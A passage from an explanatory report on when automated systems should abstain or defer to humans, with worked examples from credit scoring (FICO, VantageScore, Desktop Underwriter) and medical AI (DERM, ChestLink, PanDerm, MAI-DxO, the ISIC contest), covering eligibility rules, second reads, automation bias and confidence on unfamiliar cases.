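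FICO also argues that looser criteria would help few people. It counts about 16.2 million people with stale files and divides them into two groups. About 7.4 million are "credit retired", with a median age of 73, mostly excellent repayment histories and little interest in new loans. The other 8.8 million have a median age of 43 and seem to have lost access to credit after financial trouble. FICO estimates that 94% of this younger group would score 620 or below, so only about 530,000 would score higher.

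These figures are less decisive than they look. The Gini index of 0.147 describes people with no accounts, who are very different from a retired homeowner with a spotless record. FICO estimated that 94% would score 620 or below by using a benchmark score with looser criteria, the kind of score it considers unreliable. A direct test of the six-month rule would compare files with five months of history to files with seven, and neither figure does this. VantageScore's 33 million counts the people who get a score but doesn't measure how accurate those scores are.

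FICO proposes testing whether a given score means the same risk for newly scored people as for everyone else, a useful test that would apply to both companies. Suppose 2% of ordinary borrowers with a score of 700 default, but 6% of newly scored borrowers with the same score do. A lender that charged both groups the same interest rate would lose money on the second, even if the score ranked people well within each group.

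Past loans can't easily settle the matter. FICO cites an analysis by the consultancy Milliman as evidence that its newer score, 10T, is the most predictive. The analysis used historical data from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American mortgages from lenders. But nearly all of the borrowers already had a FICO score when they applied, so their loans are weak evidence about the people FICO declines to score.

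Both sides also have a commercial interest in the answer. FICO sells credit scores, including some that use telephone, utility and bank-account data, and it recommends those as the solution for people with thin or stale files. VantageScore's owners compile and sell credit records, and every additional person with a score is a potential sale.

VantageScore and FICO now compete most fiercely in mortgages. In early September 2026, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, opened VantageScore 4.0 to all lenders that sell to them (Liezel Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*). At the end of the month, the two companies had still not adopted FICO's 10T (Sinnock, 2026, *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore*). In September, 37% of applications to Fannie Mae's underwriting software included a VantageScore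 4.0 score (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore*). By late November, VantageScore had over 20% of the mortgage securitization market (Rodriguez, 2026, *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*). This rapid adoption is not evidence that the looser criteria are sound, because a lender may choose a score for its price or because more applicants qualify with it.

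### Loans that Desktop Underwriter will not assess

Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter (DU) software assesses a whole mortgage application, including the borrower's income, savings and debts, and returns a recommendation to the lender. Fannie Mae's *Chapter B3-2, Desktop Underwriter (DU)* lists four possible recommendations, each with its own rules.

| Recommendation | Did DU assess the risk? | Meaning | What the lender does next |
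|---|---|---|---|
| Approve/Eligible | Yes | The risk is acceptable and the loan meets Fannie Mae's rules | Can sell the loan to Fannie Mae |
| Approve/Ineligible | Yes | The risk is acceptable but the loan breaks an eligibility rule | Usually has to fix the problem before selling the loan |
| Refer with Caution | Yes | The risk is too high | Checks the data and may underwrite manually |
| Out of Scope | No | DU cannot assess this kind of loan or borrower | Must underwrite manually |

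"Out of Scope" is a clear example of abstention. It means that DU is "unable to underwrite the particular product, mortgage, or borrower", according to the official text reprinted in Homebuyer.com's series *Fannie Mae Guidelines*.

Despite its similar name, "Refer with Caution" means that DU has assessed the application and found a combination of risk factors that makes serious delinquency too likely. Under the text reprinted in *Fannie Mae Guidelines*, the lender should look for mistakes in the application and credit report, and for relevant information that DU did not have, such as an illness that explains some missed payments. The lender can then correct the data and resubmit. If the recommendation stays the same, the lender may, but does not have to, underwrite the loan manually, provided Fannie Mae accepts manually underwritten loans of that kind.

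Suppose one applicant has heavy debts and several recent late payments, and another wants a type of mortgage that Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter (DU) does not cover. DU has found evidence against the first applicant but none against the second. A lender that treated both results as a "no" would penalize the second applicant for a limit of the software. Fannie Mae requires manual underwriting for out-of-scope loans so that someone assesses them before they count as good or bad risks. Fannie Mae's *B3-1-01, Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025) has lenders weigh the borrower's equity, credit history, savings and income, and how these factors combine.

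Rules can also let a system assess people about whom it has less evidence, but only for safer loans. For example, DU accepts applications in which no borrower has a credit score. Under the conditions Fannie Mae published in February 2024, all the borrowers had to live in the property, and the loan had to have a fixed rate, be within the standard limit, and fund either a purchase or a refinancing that released little cash. A borrower without a score who wanted to buy a home to rent out was therefore ineligible for this route, whatever DU would have predicted.

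None of these rules can ensure that the data are true, so an application with an invented salary can still meet every eligibility rule. DU warns about some suspicious patterns, such as an unusually large number of resubmissions, which may mean that someone is adjusting the figures until the loan passes. But Fannie Mae's *B3-2-11, DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022) cautions that these warnings do not change the recommendation, and that their absence does not mean Fannie Mae has accepted the data.

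### Lesions that DERM may not assess

The NHS has used DERM, the skin-lesion classifier, since April 2020. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows hospitals to use it for three years while they collect more evidence. DERM can discharge patients from the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist's review, though some hospitals have a clinician do a second read.

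Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, analyzed the company's data from services in Birmingham and London. DERM's sensitivity for any skin cancer was 96.1% and its specificity 65.4%. The sensitivity figure includes cancers that DERM classified as a different cancer, as it often did with squamous and basal cell carcinomas.

They also estimated that, without a second read, DERM would send about 4,770 of every 10,000 eligible lesions to a dermatologist and discharge 5,230. Around 80 of the discharged lesions, or one in 65, would be cancers. Most of these would be basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread, but about 20 would be melanomas or squamous cell carcinomas. The true number of cancers could be somewhat higher, because most lesions that looked benign were not biopsied, so a cancer that both DERM and the dermatologist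 missed would count as a correct discharge.

These results apply only to the lesions that DERM is allowed to assess. It is not allowed to assess lesions on the palms or soles (acral lesions), on mucous membranes such as the lining of the mouth, under or around the nails, or hidden by hair. NICE notes that acral lesions typically go straight to a dermatologist. In the company's records from April 2020 to November 2023, about 25% of lesions on the urgent pathway were ineligible. Results for one version of DERM show that this share varies between hospitals.

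| Share of all patients | Birmingham | West Suffolk |
|---|---|---|
| Not assessed by DERM | 25% | 17% |
| Assessed, and sent by DERM to a dermatologist | 44% | 62% |
| Assessed, and labelled non-malignant | 31% | 21.6% |

Ineligible lesions limit how much work DERM can save. Walton and colleagues estimate that it could roughly halve referrals to dermatologists, but only among eligible lesions. If 25% of lesions are ineligible and DERM discharges 52% of the rest, it discharges 39% of the total. In this comparison, the shares it discharged were below 39% even before the second reads, in which clinicians referred some of those patients to a dermatologist.

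DERM does not seem to have a label for a lesion that fits none of its categories. The labels listed in NICE's guidance and in Walton and colleagues' report cover only three cancers, three early or borderline conditions and several benign growths. The software can reject a bad photograph, and it assigns the most serious label when a lesion has features of several, but neither function detects that a lesion falls outside the list.

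The short list also causes problems with harmless conditions. Dermatologists who advised NICE pointed out that DERM recognizes only a few kinds of benign lesion, while a dermatologist would typically diagnose the others at the first appointment. A patient with an inflammatory skin condition might correctly leave the cancer pathway but then have to wait for a non-urgent appointment to get a diagnosis. An eligibility rule can't prevent this, because it is applied before anyone knows which disease the patient has.

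### Checks before a scan is read

Radiology departments can automate more of their rules than skin clinics can, because the header of a scan file usually records the patient's age, the part of the body, the direction of the view, and the make and model of the machine. Software for adult chest X-rays can use the header to reject X-rays of children, X-rays of knees, side views, and images from machines that the developer never tested.

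Headers can be wrong. Mark Güld and colleagues at Aachen University Hospital reported in 2002 that 90 of the 580 images they checked, or about 15%, had a false entry for the body part. Newer equipment may well do better, but a rule that relies on the header is only as reliable as the entries. Some products therefore also use a small classifier to check the body part and view from the image itself. Similar models check image quality, detecting problems such as poor exposure or a picture that cuts off the base of the lungs. All of these models can make mistakes too.

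A rule about machines also has to be specific enough. In the Swiss mammography study, a list of approved makes would have excluded the Philips machines, on which the software gave unusually low scores. But such a list would not have helped in London, where Google's system recalled far more women imaged on one Hologic machine than on another. The rule there would have had to specify the model, and perhaps the machine's software version. That would mean more testing for the developer and more exclusions for the hospital.

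ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, combines checks like these with a very cautious threshold. It reports chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only those it classifies as normal with high confidence, and it received European certification for this in 2022. Louis Plesner and colleagues tested it in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), using X-rays of 1,529 adults from four Danish hospitals. Specialist radiologists judged 429 normal and 1,100 abnormal. ChestLink classified 120 of the normal X-rays and 10 of the abnormal ones as normal. It would therefore have reported 130 X-rays on its own and declined the other 1,399, or 91%.

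ChestLink's sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the hospitals' original reports, although radiologists may leave out findings they consider unimportant. Of ChestLink's 130 normal reports, 10 would have been wrong, or one in 13, and one of those 10 X-rays showed a critical abnormality. These errors barely lower the sensitivity because so many of the X-rays were abnormal.

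Most of the 1,399 X-rays went to radiologists because ChestLink's confidence that they were normal was too low, not because they broke an eligibility rule. The study had already applied one such rule by including only posteroanterior X-rays, in which the beam enters from behind and the patient usually stands. Patients too ill to stand generally have a different view, often taken with a portable machine. ChestLink's share of all chest X-rays in a hospital could therefore be even smaller.

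The same group tested another commercial product on 1,961 patients in 2024 and varied the threshold. When they required a sensitivity of 99.9%, the software cleared 24.5% of the unremarkable X-rays. It cleared 47.1% at 99% and 52.7% at 98%. The software can therefore decline far fewer X-rays if a department accepts a few more mistakes, but the trade soon becomes a bad one. Going from 99% to 98% would double the number of abnormal X-rays missed, from about 12 to about 25, and clear only 41 more unremarkable ones.

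### Unfamiliar cases that look eligible

The main objection to eligibility rules is that they cover only the problems someone foresaw. For example, a Merkel cell carcinoma on an adult's bare forearm meets DERM's rules on age, location and hair, so the rules allow the software to assess it. Similarly, in credit scoring, a borrower's file could meet both of FICO's conditions during the pause in student loan payments, even though a clean record no longer meant what it had before the pause.

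Studies of overall accuracy are unlikely to reveal such failures. Walton and colleagues note that there are 45 types of skin cancer besides melanoma and the two common carcinomas. In one study they reviewed, about 13.3% of the 8,571 lesions were cancers, but only 0.2% were these rarer types. If DERM had missed all the rarer cancers, its overall sensitivity would have fallen by only about 1.5 percentage points.

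One reply is to make referral the default. ChestLink does this by reporting only X-rays that look normal, so an unfamiliar disease reaches a radiologist as long as it makes the X-ray look abnormal. DERM favours the more serious label, which has a similar effect. Neither approach protects against a dangerous disease that looks harmless, although DERM's discharged patients receive advice that may help catch some missed cancers later.

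Another reply is that people can add rules as they discover failures. After a study like the Swiss one, a manufacturer could exclude Philips machines within days, without retraining the model. But a rule added later doesn't help the first patients affected. Someone also has to notice the pattern, which is much harder for a disease that a clinic sees once a year than for a make of machine that it uses every day.

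Hospitals can also combine rules with a separate test for unfamiliar cases. In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 scans were unfamiliar, and the test flagged 82% of those and missed 36. If 120 of the 200 show the wrong part of the body and a header check stops all of them, only 80 unfamiliar scans reach the test, and it misses about 14.

But the test still flags 490 familiar scans, so only 66 of its 556 flags (12%) are correct, down from 25%. It would probably also miss more than 14 of the 80 remaining scans, because these are likely to be near cases, which are harder to detect. A hospital that already has good rules should therefore evaluate a test on the cases that pass those rules, since a test that does well on misrouted scans may add very little.

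### Accuracy after exclusions

The other objection is that exclusions make a system look better than it is. The studies of DERM that reported the figure left out between 15.6% and 27.4% of the lesions or patients they could have included. Walton and colleagues rated all the DERM studies at high risk of bias for this reason, and think that leaving out lesions under the nails or in areas with body hair or tattoos probably improved DERM's results significantly.

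Excluding hard cases from a study can overstate a classifier's sensitivity. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 skin cancers, 250 of them in places that are hard to photograph. A classifier catches 96% of the other 750 and would catch 80% of the hard ones. Its sensitivity is 96% if the study excludes the hard cases and 92% if it includes them. Across all 1,000 cancers, it would miss 80, twice the 40 expected from the 96% figure.

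Defenders of eligibility rules can reply that 96% is the right figure if the clinic applies the same exclusions as the study. The 250 patients with hard cases go to a dermatologist, so the classifier's weakness on those lesions never affects them. This reply is good, and the same reasoning justifies reporting selective risk for the cases a model answers. But selective risk is informative only alongside coverage, so an accuracy figure for DERM also needs the share of lesions it excludes. The company assumed in its economic model that DERM could assess 81% of lesions, but judging by its own records, the share is about 75%. NICE has asked for more evidence on this share and on how it compares with the share that dermatologists can assess from photographs.

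The reply also doesn't justify every comparison with dermatologists. Comparing DERM's results on eligible lesions with those of a clinic that accepts everyone would be misleading, because the clinic's dermatologists also have to diagnose lesions on palms, nails and scalps, which are ineligible for DERM. A fair comparison uses the same lesions for both. One study that did this found a sensitivity of 96.0% for DERM and 93.8% for dermatologists who saw the patients in person, but a specificity of 45.0% for DERM and 77.4% for the dermatologists.

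Finally, the published accuracy holds only while staff keep to the exclusions. If a busy clinic started submitting lesions on the soles of the feet, many of the photographs would presumably pass DERM's image checks, but the figure of 96.1% would not apply to them.

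## The view that abstention can be avoided

Confidence thresholds, tests for unfamiliar cases, learned referral and eligibility rules are all ways to identify cases that a model should not decide. Some clinicians and patients would rather have a qualified person review every case, so that nobody has to predict where the model will fail. Some developers hope to train models so broadly that few cases fall outside their competence, or to let a model order more tests when it is unsure. Either approach would greatly reduce a hospital's need for a model that can abstain.

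### A second read for every discharge

Universal review is attractive because it can still work when every automatic safeguard fails. If a classifier labels a Merkel cell carcinoma "benign" with 95% confidence, a dermatologist still looks at the photograph and may see that something is wrong. People and software also tend to make different mistakes. According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review of the research, radiologists often err through fatigue or distraction, whereas software often fails on unfamiliar data or for lack of context. If their errors only partly overlap, the two together should miss less than either alone.

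The NHS has tried this with DERM. In a second read, a clinician checks the lesions that DERM labelled benign, since a dermatologist reviews the others anyway. NICE cites an estimate that if DERM alone has a sensitivity of 95%, a second read would raise it to about 98%. The service would then miss about 20 of every 1,000 cancers instead of 50.

The second readers also kept many patients on the urgent pathway, overturning 40% to 50% of DERM's proposed discharges at two NHS trusts in a 2023 study by Thomas and colleagues. The table applies these rates to Walton and colleagues' estimate for 10,000 eligible lesions. The figures come from different services, so the last column is only a rough guide.

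| Per 10,000 eligible lesions | DERM alone | DERM with a second read |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a dermatologist | 4,770 | 6,860 to 7,390 |
| Discharged | 5,230 | 2,610 to 3,140 |
| Cancers among those discharged | 80 | 32 |

The second readers would send back more than 2,000 lesions to find 48 more cancers, or roughly one cancer for every 50 lesions. Sending back 45% of the discharges at random would have found 36. So the readers seem to do better than chance, but much of the gain may come from sending back so many lesions.

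Second reads also use up the time that DERM was supposed to save. NICE cites a 2021 report of 659 consultant dermatologists in the NHS in England and 159 full-time vacancies. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* reports that more than 650,000 people joined the urgent skin cancer pathway in 2023/24, and that 120,000 of them did not get a diagnosis or an all-clear within the standard 28 days.

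Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that dropping second reads would save a trust about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000 for every 10,000 referrals. The company has an interest in a high figure, but the £60,000 is at least consistent with its prices. It charges £17 for a second read, so £60,000 would pay for about 3,500 reads, which is roughly the number of patients DERM discharges out of 10,000.

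NHS England treats the second read mostly as a temporary measure. It advises hospitals new to DERM to consider second reads at first, and says they can move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". Skin Analytics dates this advice to December 2025. Patients with black or brown skin should get a second read throughout the three years of evidence gathering, because DERM has assessed fewer of them.

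A trial period is a good way to find out whether staff take sharp photographs and apply DERM's exclusions correctly, but it is a much weaker check on the software. Walton and colleagues estimate that about 20 of the 5,230 discharged lesions would be melanomas or squamous cell carcinomas. At that rate, a hospital that reviewed 300 discharges would have about a one in three chance of seeing no such cancer. A disease as rare as Merkel cell carcinoma might not appear for years.

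### When reviewers follow the machine

Review protects patients only if the reviewer disagrees with the model when it is wrong. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's answer when their own evidence contradicts it, can prevent this.

In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers gave only correct suggestions in a practice set, then gave wrong ones for 12 of the next 40 mammograms.

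| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The readers had to choose the exact category, so 19.8% does not mean that they missed four cancers in five. But *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* notes that experts were as easily misled as trainees when the system suggested too low a category. A second reader of DERM's discharges has to catch errors in the same direction.

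A hospital could easily overlook the problem if it measured only its reviewers' overall accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 95% of cases, and a reviewer is right 80% of the time when the model is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. The reviewer's overall accuracy is 77%, close to that of a second reviewer who ignores the model and is right 80% of the time. But if the model makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, the first reviewer corrects 100 of them and the second corrects 400.

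More accurate software may also make reviewers less likely to notice its mistakes. Lee and colleagues had 30 radiologists and residents read 120 chest X-rays, half of which showed malignant nodules. A more accurate AI system improved the readers' results but also made them more inclined to accept its suggestions.

Explaining a model's predictions does not seem to protect clinicians from its errors. In a randomized study, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly without AI. Accurate predictions raised their accuracy by about 3 to 4 percentage points, but systematically biased predictions lowered it by 9 to 11 points. Showing clinicians an explanation of each prediction did not prevent this drop.

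A more recent dermatology experiment is more reassuring. In *The art of diagnosing rare skin tumors*, Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2025) used images of 200 rare tumours with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. An international panel of dermatologists judged whether each tumour was malignant, first from the dermoscopic image alone, then with close-up photographs and patient information, and finally with the prediction of Moleanalyzer Pro, a commercial neural network.

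| | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 66.7% | 56.4% | 0.634 |
| Dermatologists with photographs and patient information | 80.3% | 65.1% | 0.839 |
| The same dermatologists with the network's prediction | 81.3% | 64.0% | Unchanged |

The network was poor at this task, but its advice barely changed the dermatologists' judgements, perhaps because they had already considered each tumour without it. The advice also did not improve their accuracy on misclassified cases.

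DERM's second readers do not seem to have suffered from automation bias, since they overturned 40% to 50% of its discharges. They may have been cautious because sending back a healthy patient uses up an appointment, whereas discharging someone with melanoma can be fatal. This caution may not last. Only about one in 65 of DERM's discharges is a cancer, so second readers will mostly see the software being right, and the radiology review warns that an expert's early distrust may turn into overreliance with familiarity.

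Hospitals can reduce automation bias by having people read first. In one large breast-screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram, and software then checked the ones they had both cleared. An arbitrator reviewed any that the software flagged as suspicious. This process found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with few extra recalls. But radiologists still do all their usual reading, so the extra reviews add to their work.

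In a simulation on more than 280,000 mammography examinations, software acted as the second reader, and a second radiologist read an examination only if the software disagreed with the first. This removed up to 87% of second human readings. Screening programmes with two readers can adopt this and still have a person read every examination. A skin clinic usually has only one dermatologist per photograph, so a dermatologist who read first would be doing the whole job without DERM.

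Universal review also depends on having people who can diagnose without help. If software marks the abnormality before a trainee has looked at a scan, the trainee loses a chance to practise finding it and may later be more likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

### Training on more diseases

Broader training reduces the number of cases that fall outside a model's competence. A skin classifier trained on all 225 conditions in Google's collection, instead of only the 26 common ones, would at least have a chance of identifying the rare ones. Patients with rare conditions would then depend less on a detector or a tired reviewer.

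In a study published in *JAMA Dermatology* in June 2026, Julien Anriot, Luc Thomas and colleagues compared an AI model with physicians at diagnosing skin lesions. The test had 1,117 cases, each with photographs, a dermoscopic image and the patient's history, and deliberately included rare and atypical lesions. Smith (2026) reports in *Experienced Physicians Outperform AI Model in Skin Lesion Diagnoses* that 652 physicians took the test, some more than once.

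The researchers compared the physicians with an older neural network and two versions of PanDerm, a foundation model that developers trained on a large and varied dataset before adapting it to particular tasks. One version used only the dermoscopic image, and the other also used clinical photographs and patient information. Each lesion belonged to one of nine diagnostic categories.

| Reader or model | Accuracy across nine categories |
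|---|---|
| Physicians with more than 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| Physicians with under 3 years' experience | 68.2% |
| PanDerm with photographs and patient information | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with under 1 year's experience | 59.1% |
| Older neural network | 56.7% |

The 68.2% figure presumably covers physicians with one to three years' experience, since it is higher than the average for all physicians. The results are good evidence that broader training helps. The image-only version of PanDerm beat the older network by 15.5 percentage points, came within two points of the experts, and did about as well as physicians with three to ten years' experience.

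PanDerm looked even better at separating malignant lesions from benign ones. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports an AUC of 0.91 for the model, compared with 0.78 for the physicians' consensus. PanDerm correctly identified 94% of benign lesions as benign, compared with 65% for the physicians. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.82, which implies a sensitivity of only about 70%, so it would miss roughly three in ten malignant lesions at that threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms. The most experienced physicians, however, had the highest sensitivity in the study.

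The version given more information did worse, which surprised the researchers. Their likely explanation, quoted by McNulty (2026) in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, is that PanDerm had trained on close-up clinical photographs, while the test photographs were more distant and complex. Even as a model learns more diseases, accepting more kinds of input can therefore add ways for a case to differ from its training data.

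### The rare cases that remain

PanDerm's overall score, like DERM's, can hide failures on rare lesions. Thomas explains in HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that Anriot and colleagues' test included very rare tumours such as Merkel cell carcinoma. However, the accuracy of 72.2% covers common and rare lesions together.

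Vollmer and colleagues tested the neural network Moleanalyzer Pro on 200 tumours, all of them rare, and its AUC was 0.634, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. However, the network only separates malignant from benign lesions, and a foundation model might do better on the same tumours.

Many of the malignant lesions that both versions of PanDerm missed seemed to be on the palms, soles or other acral sites, a weakness that DERM's makers avoid by excluding such lesions. The researchers suspect that public training collections contain too few acral melanomas, so even a foundation model trained on a great many photographs may have had very few examples of the disease.

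Thomas doubts that more images will soon close the gap with experts. PanDerm learned from two million images, and collecting many more with known diagnoses would be very expensive. Dermatologists also keep revising how they classify diseases, so the categories a model must learn keep changing. Thomas concedes that a model may one day overtake the experts. The improvement over the older network suggests this is quite possible, at least for diseases with enough photographs.

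Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) lists other limits of the study. Most of the physicians were French, most patients were of European ancestry, and few patients had darker skin. A model that came close to experts on these patients might do worse on others.

Broader training can also make the remaining failures harder to find. As in the earlier example of the 10,000 scans, when unfamiliar cases are rarer, a smaller share of a test's flags are correct. Patients are better off because far fewer of them get an unreliable answer, but whoever checks the flags will see mostly false alarms, and a person who reviews every case will find errors even less often.

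### Asking for more evidence

A model that is unsure can sometimes ask for more information instead of abstaining, as doctors routinely do. We can work out when this is worthwhile using the losses from the earlier illustration of Chow's rule. With a loss of 100 for a missed cancer and 2 for a review, a lesion with a 10% probability of cancer went to the dermatologist.

Suppose a further test is positive for 90% of cancers and 10% of benign lesions. Of 100 such lesions, 10 are cancers and 90 are benign, so the test is positive for 9 of each. The 18 positive lesions each have a 50% probability of cancer and go to the dermatologist, for a total loss of 36. The other 82 include one cancer, so if the model labels them all benign, it adds a loss of 100. The average loss is 1.36 per lesion, so the test is worthwhile if using it adds less than 0.64 per lesion. It also reduces the dermatologist's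 reviews by 82 out of 100.

Microsoft has built a system, MAI-DxO, that works in this step-by-step way, and described it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) and in a paper in *Science*. It simulates a panel of doctors working on a case together. It first decides what to ask about the patient's history and which physical examination findings matter. It then orders tests, considers the results and orders more if it needs them, revising its possible diagnoses as it goes, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

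EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports how MAI-DxO performed on simulated versions of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a set of more typical emergency cases.

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 83% | 36% with reference works, 22% without |
| Emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025) reported a score of up to 85% on cases from the journal, more than four times the physicians' rate. The newer comparison is fairer because it includes physicians who could consult textbooks and online references. It still leaves out specialist teams, who would normally handle such cases.

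The system probably performs well partly because a general-purpose language model can use a patient's whole record and is not limited to a closed list of diagnoses. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was failing. The model correctly connected the symptoms to the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. The example accompanies a Harvard study of emergency patients that used o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024 (Angelo, *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, 2026).

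Asking for more evidence works best on ambiguous cases, where the right diagnosis is among the possibilities and a test can settle it. For an unfamiliar disease, the system first has to come up with the right diagnosis or a test that would reveal it. MAI-DxO failed to find the expected diagnosis in about 52 of the 304 hard cases. Every case had an expected diagnosis, so the score doesn't show whether the system would recognize a case it cannot solve. Testing that would require a record of how certain the system was when it was wrong.

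The simulation could not show what happens to patients either. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. A version that economized on tests still scored 81% on the hard cases, but its costs were estimates. Real tests can also cause delay, discomfort and false alarms. In skin cancer, a biopsy often settles the diagnosis, and a clinician has to perform it, so requesting more evidence may send the patient to the same dermatologist as a referral would.

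## Whether confidence falls when a medical model meets an unfamiliar case

Selective prediction can stop an unfamiliar case only if the model gives it low confidence. People who would rely on confidence alone expect unfamiliar cases to get low confidence often enough, while people who want a separate test or fixed limits expect many of them to get confident answers. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests, in which researchers give a model cases they know to be unfamiliar or unanswerable. Reports from hospitals are rarer and seldom record how confident the software was.

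### Skin diseases missing from the training images

In 2019 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) held a contest that included diseases the classifiers had not been trained on. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) describes the design and results. Entrants received 25,331 dermoscopic training images of eight conditions from hospitals in Vienna and Barcelona. Of the 8,238 test images, 2,047 showed none of the eight, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*. These were mostly scars and harmless inflammatory conditions. Entrants could label them "unknown", a ninth category for which the organizers supplied no training examples.

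The winning team collected its own images of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other harmless changes, and trained a model on them. Other teams allowed a model with eight labels to assign none of them, or used the entropy of its probabilities to measure uncertainty.

Every entry did poorly on the unknown images. The 25 best algorithms recognized 11% of them on average, about the same as random guessing among nine labels, and the winning algorithm recognized 1.6%. The top 25 labelled 47% of the unknown images as cancers, most often basal cell carcinoma, probably because these carcinomas are pink, like scars and inflamed skin. A clinic that acted on those labels would have done many needless biopsies.

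The unknown images were hard for people too. Eighteen dermatologists recognized 26% of the ones they saw, compared with 6% for the average algorithm. On most of the eight familiar conditions, the algorithms did better than the dermatologists.

The scoring gave teams little reason to concentrate on unknown diseases. An entry's score was its average accuracy across the nine categories, so the unknown category counted for one ninth of the score although it made up a quarter of the images. An entry that ignored it lost at most 11 points, and one that looked for unknown diseases lost points in the other categories for each familiar lesion it rejected by mistake. The winner scored 63.6%, while a method that Sun Yat-sen University built specifically to reject unknown classes came eighth on ISIC's leaderboard, with 55.7%. The winner's 1.6% is therefore not a fair measure of what was possible in 2019.

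The contest is only indirect evidence about confidence, because Combalia and colleagues report the algorithms' labels but not their confidence levels. Some teams used entropy to find the unknown images, but they still did poorly at it.

Detection has improved since, but the 2025 method described earlier still missed more than half of near cases. Some later work does not test unfamiliar cases. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* used the contest's test set but removed all the unknown images, because its model had only eight labels. Accuracy on the remaining 6,191 images does not show what the model would do with a patient with eczema.

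### Familiar diseases at another hospital

The contest's best algorithm had an accuracy, averaged over the categories, of 82.0% on images from the Vienna hospital and 58.8% on images from the Barcelona hospital. Both hospitals had supplied training images, so accuracy might have fallen further on images from a new hospital. The organizers had chosen the Barcelona images to resemble everyday practice, with more variation in quality.

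The median entry scored 68% on the Vienna images, 49% on the Barcelona images of familiar conditions, and 42% when the unknown diseases were included. Most of the drop therefore came from familiar conditions that looked different, rather than from unknown diseases. For example, the top 25 algorithms correctly labelled 82% of moles without a crust but only 35% of moles with one.

On one group of images from Vienna, the same algorithms correctly labelled 99% of the moles and none of the melanomas. Combalia and colleagues think this happened because the proportions of moles and melanomas differed between image sources. If nearly all the training images in a certain style show moles, a network can learn to treat that style as a sign of a mole. This association would then tend to make the network mislabel a melanoma in that style as a mole, and do so with confidence.

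Using a model on a different group of patients can have a similar effect. A 2026 review found that models built for adults did worse on children's scans, especially for children under two, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging*. One program for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays had a sensitivity of only 19% in children.

### Why confidence can stay high

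In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) degraded familiar satellite images step by step to see what happened to confidence. They used 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into features, and trained a simple final layer on each to classify scenes in clean images. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity.

They then measured how much accuracy improved when the model withheld its answers on the 10% of images where it was least confident. Suppose a model gets 840 of 1,000 clean images right, and its 100 least confident answers include 60 of its 160 errors. It gets 800 of the other 900 right, so abstaining raises accuracy from 84% to 88.9%. If heavy cloud reduces the number of right answers to 340, and the 100 least confident answers still include only 60 errors, the model gets 300 of the other 900 right. Abstaining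 then lowers accuracy slightly, from 34% to 33.3%.

In the experiment, the average gain fell to zero as the damage became severe. For four of the 16 encoders it went slightly below zero.

Some of this fall follows arithmetically from low accuracy. When a model is wrong on 850 of 1,000 images, withholding 100 raises its accuracy only from 15% to 16.7%, even if all 100 are errors. The last column of the table below shows the gain from a perfect ranking at each average accuracy.

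| Damage | Average accuracy | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 9.3 points |
| Motion blur, grade 3 | 66% | 7.3 points |
| Motion blur, grade 5 | 47% | 5.2 points |
| Cloud, grade 3 | 34% | 3.8 points |
| Cloud, grade 5 | 15% | 1.7 points |
| Sensor noise, grade 5 | 8% | 0.9 points |

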